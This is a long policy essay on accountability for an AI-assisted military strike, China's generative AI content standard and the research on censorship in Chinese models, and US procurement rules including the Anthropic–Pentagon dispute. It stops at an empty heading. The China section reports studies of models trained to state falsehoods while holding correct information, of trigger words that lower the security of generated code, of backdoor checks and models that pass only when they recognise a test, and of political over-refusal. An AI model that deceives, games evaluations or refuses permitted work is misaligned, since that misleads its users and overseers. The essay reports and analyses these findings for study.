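Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, commanders are mainly at fault. If staff instead relied on Maven for warnings it was never built to give, the fault lies more with whoever bought the system and trained the staff. Both could be true, because the target-development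 platform may not be Maven. Only the military's own records could show what happened.

There is no public evidence that a large language model contributed to the Minab strike. Albergotti writes that Maven takes in document summaries from models such as Anthropic's Claude. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), the government said in a court case over an Elon Musk company's data centre that it had used the company's AI to enable strikes on Iran. Neither Albergotti nor Akram-Boshar connects a model to the school.

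### Which rules applied

The American rules on AI barely covered the strike. If a human made the decision, Maven was not acting as an autonomous weapon, so the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 would not have applied to it. M-25-21 excludes military targeting systems. The 2024 framework was formally still in force on the day of the strike, but was rescinded while the inquiry's findings were still secret.

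The law of war did apply, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do so and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission also found that the school was the intended target and was not hit by a stray missile (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). That finding doesn't show that anyone knew the building was a school, and an individual's criminal guilt depends heavily on that knowledge.

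American military law has a charge that is easier to prove. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026) quotes a legal analysis that recommends Article 92 of the military code, which punishes failure to obey orders and dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to show that an officer had a duty to verify the target and culpably neglected it, but not that the officer meant to hit a school. Article 92 would be harder to use if dozens of people each relied on a database, a colleague or a program to have checked the target already.

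### Who could assign responsibility

Several bodies have some power over the case, but the one with the best evidence is part of the department that carried out the strike.

| Body | What it can do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inquiry | Establish the facts and recommend discipline | Opened in March 2026; findings unreleased on 26 November |
| Military courts | Try individuals, for example under Article 92 | Depend largely on what the inquiry found |
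| Congress | Demand records, hold hearings, withhold money | Lawmakers demanded the findings in July |
| US civil courts | Award damages | Very unlikely to hear the case |
| UN fact-finding mission | Investigate and publish | Found grounds for a war crime; US did not respond |
| International Criminal Court | Try individuals | Neither country is a member |

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. An investigation opened in March, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with questions in March, and lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe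 of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said that the department planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. The report was still secret three weeks after the elections, and almost everything the public knows about the inquiry comes from leaks.

The families have almost no legal remedy. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the government had linked to chemical weapons. The owners called this a mistake and sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to judge the case because that would mean second-guessing the president's decision to attack. An American judge would probably treat a lawsuit over Minab the same way. The Pentagon may make voluntary payments to civilians it harms, but the law limits these to people a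 commander considers friendly to the United States. The Diplomatic Insight's *How 'Epic Fury' Exposed International Humanitarian Law's Fatal Gap* adds that neither families nor foreign states can force the release of the targeting records.

Iran once had a better option. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. Iran had relied partly on a 1955 friendship treaty that gave the court power over disputes between the two countries, but the United States has since ended that treaty. Iran could still invite the International Criminal Court to investigate, but the court could then also investigate Iranian officials, whom the same UN mission accuses of crimes against humanity.

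Even without a court ruling or a published report, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Defenders of self-regulation can fairly cite this, since a commander can fix a procedure much faster than a legislature can. But before the war, Hegseth had "eviscerated" the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, in the words of Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026). The unreleased review reportedly named reduced staffing as a factor, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Three weeks after the strike, the Pentagon was making Maven a permanent programme with stable funding, according to a memo described in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

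The law of war already bans bombing schools, but a civil AI statute could have added duties that apply earlier and leave a record. The EU AI Act, for example, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose. A similar duty on the military would have made someone answerable for the gap between the analyst's 2019 note and the target list. An army could also meet a deadline like California's 15 days for incident reports by reporting secretly to an inspector outside its own department. That independent inspector would then have had an account of Minab by mid-March.

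## What China's content and value rules require of models, and what they do to them

China has the most detailed rules on what a model may say and which values its answers must reflect, and its officials present them as safety rules. But AI safety researchers usually use "safety" to mean that a model won't deceive its developer, escape human control or help someone build a weapon. If China's rules also reduce those dangers, other countries benefit from them. Rules that only make models agree with the government don't make them safer in this sense, and could make them less safe by training them to hide what they know.

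### From training data to approval

The duties of a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public begin with Article 4 of the central government's Interim Measures. The company must uphold the core socialist values and keep out prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or anything that harms "the nation's image". It must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and business ethics, protect other people's health, reputation and privacy, and work to make the chatbot's answers more accurate.

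The core socialist values are twelve terms that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, harmony, patriotism and honesty. Engineers can't easily test a chatbot for values such as harmony, so companies need a list of what a model must not produce. The main list is in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" in its number means that it is recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction links it to the filing that many companies must complete. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

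The company would work through the standard roughly as follows:

1. **Choosing data.** The company samples each source, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company can't use that source. It checks again after collection.
2. **Filtering.** It filters all the training data, for example with a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious terms, which it updates every week. When people check a sample of at least 4,000 items, 96 percent must be clean.
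3. **Training.** It treats the safety of the model's answers as one of its main measures of quality. It can, for instance, look for questions that produce bad answers, fine-tune the model on better ones and test it again.
4. **Testing answers.** It builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
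5. **Testing refusals.** It builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. It draws at least 300 from each. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.
6. **Filing.** If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company completes a security assessment and files its algorithm with the authorities.

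The 90 percent rule allows 200 out of 2,000 answers to incite separatism, defame someone or contain some other listed risk. The standard also sets no minimum pass rate for each type of risk. It requires only 50 questions in the bank on each of the eight political and public-order risks, so a model could fail every question on four of them and still pass if all its other answers were free of listed risks.

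Regulators may be stricter in practice. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites the Carnegie Endowment as reporting that the internet regulator's teams audited models mainly for their answers to politically sensitive questions. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking political content. But CSET, which translated the standard, finds it unclear whether anyone can enforce its more demanding parts while Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

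The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything about Chinese politics, because the questions a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Its answers must not harm the national image. To count as accurate, they should conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which leaves room for an official version of events. The 90 percent test also applies to the model's raw output, before any website filtering, so the company has to change the model itself.

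The duties continue after launch. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report it. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how staff labelled it, and in serious cases they can suspend the service. These rules do not cover models that the public cannot use, including those a ministry runs for its own staff.

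### What the 31 risks leave out

The standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups:

- Eight concern core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination.
- Five concern commercial violations, such as breaches of copyright.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including health, reputation and privacy.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

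These are mostly faults in content or in how a company obtained its data. None of them covers a model that deceives its developer, resists being shut down or copies itself to another computer. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the list doesn't mention weapons or hacking. The standard also doesn't require experts to assess whether a model could help a determined attacker.

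The standard requires companies to monitor for attacks through user input and to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. A backdoor check could in principle find a secret loyalty that might help someone stage a coup. But the assessor looks for a detection method and records of its use, and the standard doesn't specify how reliable the method must be.

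Chinese experts are well aware of more severe risks. In September 2025 the government and its partners released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which grades risks by level, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in the framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the party's continuing focus on content. According to the summary site Longterm Wiki, the framework also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as risks, but is non-binding.

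Later rules have only partly filled this gap. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but gives developers no test to pass. The trial ethics rules of March 2026 leave reviews to a committee inside the organisation doing the work. So a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has numerical targets for political content but only general guidance on loss of control.

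### How often Chinese models censor their answers

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and asked each question in 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused less than 3 percent of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. One described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

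Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) used a much larger set of questions to study DeepSeek's R1 in *R1dacted*. They gathered questions on sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and another language model, then discarded any that other companies' models flagged as harmful and any that R1 did not censor. This left 10,030 prompts. R1 openly refused fewer than 3 percent of them. It gave the rest a stock answer that praised China or repeated the official position, without the written reasoning it normally produces first.

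The team then gave the same prompts to Alibaba's QwQ-32B and found only 13 clear refusals. This shows that a Chinese developer can release a capable model that seldom refuses political questions. But comparing 13 with R1's 10,030 exaggerates the difference, because the researchers selected the prompts based on R1's behaviour and counted its stock answers as censorship. R1 openly refused about 270 of the prompts.

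Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers to look for censorship. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored in the media. It returned an error or nothing for 12 of them. For another 72, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and history, and never with 20 comparison topics such as global warming. The measure is rough, because an answer can discuss a subject without using its keywords, but it catches evasive answers that a count of refusals would miss.

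These three studies give very different figures for DeepSeek's models:

| Study | Prompts | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 145 political questions, in Chinese | Refusals | About 36% |
| Naseh and colleagues | 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, in English | Open refusals | 2.7% |
| Naseh and colleagues | The same prompts | Stock answers | 97.3% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 646 censored topics, in Chinese | Errors and empty replies | 1.9% |
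| Qiu and colleagues | The same topics | Answers without any topic keyword | 11.1% |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of prompts and the definition of censorship. The form of the request also matters. R1 censored its answers to direct questions but showed no censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same sensitive subjects.

How often a model refuses also depends on where it runs, because a company can train political limits into the model, add a filter to its own website, or do both. QwQ-32B rarely refused on the researchers' machines but was much stricter on Alibaba's website. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found the same effect with ordinary questions about company reports. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 20 of them through Moonshot's service and answered all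 20 through another provider. The usual trigger was the name of a Chinese leader in the source text. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a liquor company, Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such refusals were rare overall, at fewer than one in a thousand.

A Chinese ministry that wants fewer limits can avoid the website's filter just by downloading an open-weight model, but it has to retrain the model to remove whatever the developer trained into it.

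### Models released in 2026

The most careful recent test, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), changed only the place in a request. It used 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. Four Chinese systems (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86 percent of the English requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those set in an invented place. Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

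The models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to criticise the government. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government and 42 percent of requests that only criticised it. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated complaints but removed posts that could lead to collective action. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four complied, and they correctly classified 95 percent of the criticism as not mobilising anyone. The models therefore refuse much harmless criticism even though they can distinguish it from mobilisation. One explanation is that a company risks more trouble with regulators for answering too much than for refusing too much, despite the standard's limit on refusals.

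In Chinese, the same models refused less openly. They deflected 23 percent of the political requests, for example with vague advice, compared with 2 percent in English. The gap in refusals between China and foreign countries was about 20 percentage points in Chinese, compared with 62 in English. The gap in Chinese is wider if deflections count as failures to help, but it is still smaller than in English.

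*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will assist information operations, and includes 200 prompts on claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of harmless prompts but only 18 percent of these. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 64 for Kimi K3, in Kimi's case partly because Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the prompts before they reached the model. Ten of the 19 models tested showed a drop of less than 10 points. A test that rewards all refusals would count some of this censorship as good safety behaviour.

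A model that never refuses can still be censored. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to several small Qwen models from Alibaba. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four of them. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but an automated judge gave their answers the maximum score for official framing. The older model had scored nearly as high on the questions it did answer, so the main change was that the newer models gave the official line on questions the older one had refused. This would fit the national standard's limit on refusals, though Frank didn't test whether the standard caused the change.

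Sixteen questions are too few for firm conclusions. In Frank's separate screen of 46 models, the apparent bias of one Kimi model fell from 88 points to 9 when the number of questions grew from 8 to 32. Scores also depend on the judge's standard. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3 Max zero out of ten on questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, so the score measures agreement with that position as well as accuracy.

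### How much of this comes from regulation

None of these studies shows that the Interim Measures caused the censorship. Chinese models learn partly from the Chinese internet, which has been censored for decades, so they might repeat official views even if no company trained them to. Chinese developers may also have smaller budgets than their American competitors and serve different customers.

Pan and Xu offer two reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation. If censored training text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English, but language made less difference than the developer's country. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which general differences in skill or budget wouldn't explain. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, predates the Measures. That fits the view that regulation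 causes refusals, but the model's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

Chinese rules don't produce the same behaviour in every model. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered accurately in 88 percent of the Chinese-language cases that Frank examined, with no propaganda. American models were also more cautious about China, though Chinese rules didn't oblige them to be. In the test by Liu and colleagues, they refused 23 percent of requests set in China and none set in a foreign democracy. Regulation is still the most likely reason for much of the difference between countries' models, since the regulator reports making companies change their data and filters, but nobody has measured how much it explains.

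### Whether the training spreads

Political training would matter more for safety if it changed how a model behaves on other subjects. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment by Naseh and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more answers on other sensitive Chinese subjects that the 30 examples hadn't mentioned. On biology, chemistry and physics questions, it skipped its written reasoning more often, but its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed.

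A few training examples can therefore spread political censorship to other political subjects, with only slight effects elsewhere. But it doesn't always spread. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and they censored no more than 0.3 percent of the 10,030 prompts.

The American security company CrowdStrike reported a more worrying effect in November 2025 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, according to The Hacker News (2025). DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a detail with no bearing on the programming task, it wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 27.2 percent of cases.

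The increase is about 8 percentage points, or 43 percent of the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the researchers tried 50 coding tasks with each of 121 combinations of trigger words and ran every pairing five times, for 30,250 tests. Each combination therefore had 250 runs, and the Tibet result works out to 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the original rate. Five runs of one task tend to produce similar mistakes, so 250 runs provide less information than 250 separate tasks would. With 121 combinations, a few are also likely to score high by chance.

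If the effect is real, political training might have caused it. Narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". A model that has learned to respond to Tibet or Falun Gong with hostility or evasion might carry some of that into its code. But unusual instructions can also make a model's code worse for reasons unrelated to politics. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare R1 with a version trained the same way but without the political part. DeepSeek is best placed to make that version.

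There is stronger evidence that political training makes models withhold information they have. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they had the information. When asked to check its own answers, a model identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. The researchers chose questions that the larger model answered badly, so the study doesn't show how often such falsehoods occur in normal use.

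This result counts against treating content rules as safety rules. Developers seem to have trained the models to state falsehoods while holding the correct information, a behavior safety researchers especially want to prevent. The study doesn't show that the same models are less honest about their code or test results. It suggests that the behavior is partly reversible, because training the models to answer honestly about unrelated subjects made them more truthful about the censored ones, though it didn't eliminate the falsehoods.

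Studies of models' internal activity also suggest that political training stays fairly separate from safety training. Frank compared the internal patterns linked to sensitive Chinese politics with those linked to harmful requests, such as fraud or violence. The two were almost unrelated in four of five models, and in the fifth the overlap depended on which political questions Frank used. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a distinct internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. If the two kinds of refusal are largely separate, developers can't expect training on political questions to make a model better at refusing to help with weapons, and removing the political limits shouldn't weaken safety refusals much.

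Anthropic's research on its own models helps to explain when training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in one test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although the test situations were very different from those in the training. Training on documents that explained the company's principles also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

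The Chinese standard encourages the narrower method, in which a company finds questions that the model fails, trains on them and tests again. If Anthropic's results hold for political content, which its researchers didn't study, this should produce models that do well on the question bank and change little otherwise. That would limit both the damage to unrelated abilities and any general benefit, such as avoiding harm in situations the trainers never considered.

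### Does content testing help with severe risks?

Content compliance may take time and money away from work on severe risks. A Chinese developer has to update its keyword library every week and its question banks every month, and it can lose its service over a political answer. It faces no comparable penalty for failing to test whether its model can help make a pathogen, so a company with a small testing team will probably assign its people to content compliance. This is a reasonable inference from the rules, but there is little direct evidence for it because companies don't publish how they divide their testing staff, and some may do both kinds of work well.

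The opposite view is that China is building a system it could later use to regulate severe risks. Its regulator already has a filing process, numerical pass marks, access to information about training data and the power to suspend a service. Developers must keep records and repeat their assessments after important updates. The American state laws on frontier models set no such pass marks. One standards committee, TC260, produced both the content standard and Framework 2.0. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the committee's yearly updates to the framework as a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence. The committee could turn some of the framework's concerns into test requirements without a new law.

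The procedures would transfer more easily than the tests. A bank of questions can show whether a chatbot will give dangerous instructions, but not whether an agent could break into a network over several days. It would also miss a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A 90 percent pass mark is too low for these risks, because a model that helped with one in ten requests for a biological weapon would be extremely dangerous. The tests also come too late for some of these dangers, which arise before a model is released.

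The regulator would therefore need different experts, earlier access and much stricter limits. It would also need to cover models that never reach the public, including the state's own. If a future edition of the standard added weapons and loss of control to the 31 risks, with their own pass marks, that would be good evidence that content rules had prepared the way for safety rules. For now, when a Chinese company completes its filing, foreign governments learn that the model met China's content rules, but not whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities.

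## What the US government demands of the models it buys

China's regulator sets rules for the models that companies offer to the public. The US government has no comparable law, but it can influence how developers train models by setting conditions on what it buys. If a federal contract requires a model to answer political questions in a certain way, or to decline fewer requests, a developer that wants the contract has to change its model or make a separate version for the government. Maintaining two versions costs money, so some developers may make the change for every customer.

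### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its complaints is about an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders, as Google's Gemini had done in 2024. The order covers large language models that federal agencies buy and sets two principles for them:

- Truth-seeking. A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
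- Ideological neutrality. A model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The principles can conflict. The order's definition of DEI includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. But in some experiments, American employers were less likely to call back applicants with names common among Black people, and a truthful account of that research may need one of those concepts. An official would have to decide whether a model's answer was accurate or ideological.

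The Office of Management and Budget issued the implementing guidance, memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025. It directs agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. At a minimum, vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its limits, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as details of the training, the results of bias tests and any changes a reseller made. The order directs officials, where practicable, to avoid demanding the model's parameters. It allows ideological judgments that users can see, so a vendor can meet part of the neutrality principle by publishing the model's instructions.

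The order also told the budget office to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate, and the guidance does not require agencies to apply the principles to those systems. The reason may be practical, since a military unit that studies foreign propaganda, for example, might want a model that can write it convincingly.

China's rules on values apply to every generative AI service offered to the Chinese public, and the regulator can suspend a service that breaks them. The American order applies only to models that agencies buy, and a vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. Its standard is neutrality, while China requires support for an official list of values, but officials in both countries have to judge contested answers.

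There is no good evidence that the order has changed a model. Meta said in April 2025, three months before the order, that its Llama 4 models refused less than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for an earlier model. In October OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less political bias than its predecessors. A month later Anthropic published a test that gives a model matching requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed 95 percent of the time and GPT-5 89 percent. The order may have encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to publish these figures. But Anthropic said it had trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and any company with customers in both parties has a commercial reason to do the same.

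### Versions for government customers

Security agencies are more likely to complain about refusals than about political slant. An intelligence analyst may need a summary of a captured bomb-making manual, and a public model may refuse to write one.

Anthropic made the Claude Gov models for government users, and the Pentagon has used them since March 2025. Anthropic announced them that June and said they refused less when working with classified material, understood intelligence and defence documents better, and were stronger in languages important to national security. A government version doesn't always involve new training. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI released in January 2025, mainly let agencies run OpenAI's existing models in their own part of Microsoft's cloud.

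The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon, describes how Claude Gov differs from the public version of Claude. The public version has three layers of protection: its training, software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy. Claude Gov keeps some of the trained behaviour. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. The usage policy for military customers is looser and allows offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

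Agencies want such versions because public models can refuse their prompts. In 2025, Anthropic's public model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

Much less is known about how safe the government versions are. Anthropic said Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it doesn't appear to have published the results separately. The court found that the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new Claude model themselves before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether training a model to refuse less often when working with classified documents also made it refuse less often elsewhere, for example when someone asks for help with a weapon.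 This is worth testing, since a few censored answers about Taiwan were enough to change a small Qwen model's answers on other Chinese political subjects.

### "Any lawful use" and the two limits

Before 2026 the Pentagon had no recorded objection to Anthropic as a supplier. The company received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

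In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services, in the same memorandum that told them to adopt new models within 30 days.

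Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can often buy location and browsing data from brokers without a warrant. A model could combine those records into profiles of everyone who attended a protest, and each step might be legal.

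Fox News reported that the Pentagon said it did not want to conduct mass surveillance or use autonomous weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about whether a supplier could hold the department to that by contract than about what the department planned to do.

American forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made relations worse. Media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor as a reason to doubt the company. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

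### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier.

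Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

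The formal papers came afterwards. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, after seeing Amodei's latest draft of the contract, Michael emailed him to say "I think we are very close here".

Hegseth used two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently and send disputes to different courts. On 9 March Anthropic sued in both.

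| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
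| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First decision | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main decision | Set it aside on 27 August | Upheld it, 2-1, on 25 September |

The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation partly because the country was at war with Iran. It weighed one company's limited financial loss against having judges decide how the military obtained AI during the war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

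### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She first examined the Pentagon's fear, set out in Michael's memorandum, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't do either. A deployed model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or switch it off. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, and the Pentagon tests it before deciding whether to install it.

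By this stage the government had stopped defending the claim about mid-operation interference and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes that testing would miss. The Northern District of California answered that many defence technology suppliers could tamper with an update, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only reason specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

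Lin held that distrust was not enough under section 3252. Anthropic had stated its terms openly during negotiations, whereas an adversary that sabotages or subverts a system acts in secret. The law also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth had asserted this, but the record did not show that anyone had considered the alternatives. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

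She also found that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements and by punishing the company without first letting it respond. Her retaliation finding relied partly on Michael's memorandum, which gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one of the reasons the risk had grown. She added that the government's conduct didn't fit a real fear of sabotage, since officials had kept negotiating and later discussed using the company's new Mythos model for sensitive work.

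The ruling set aside the section 3252 designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors. But Lin rejected a claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

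Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, argued that the ruling underestimated the military's uncertainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Lin's ruling still allows the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but switching is awkward if contractors have already built Claude into their own products.

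### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

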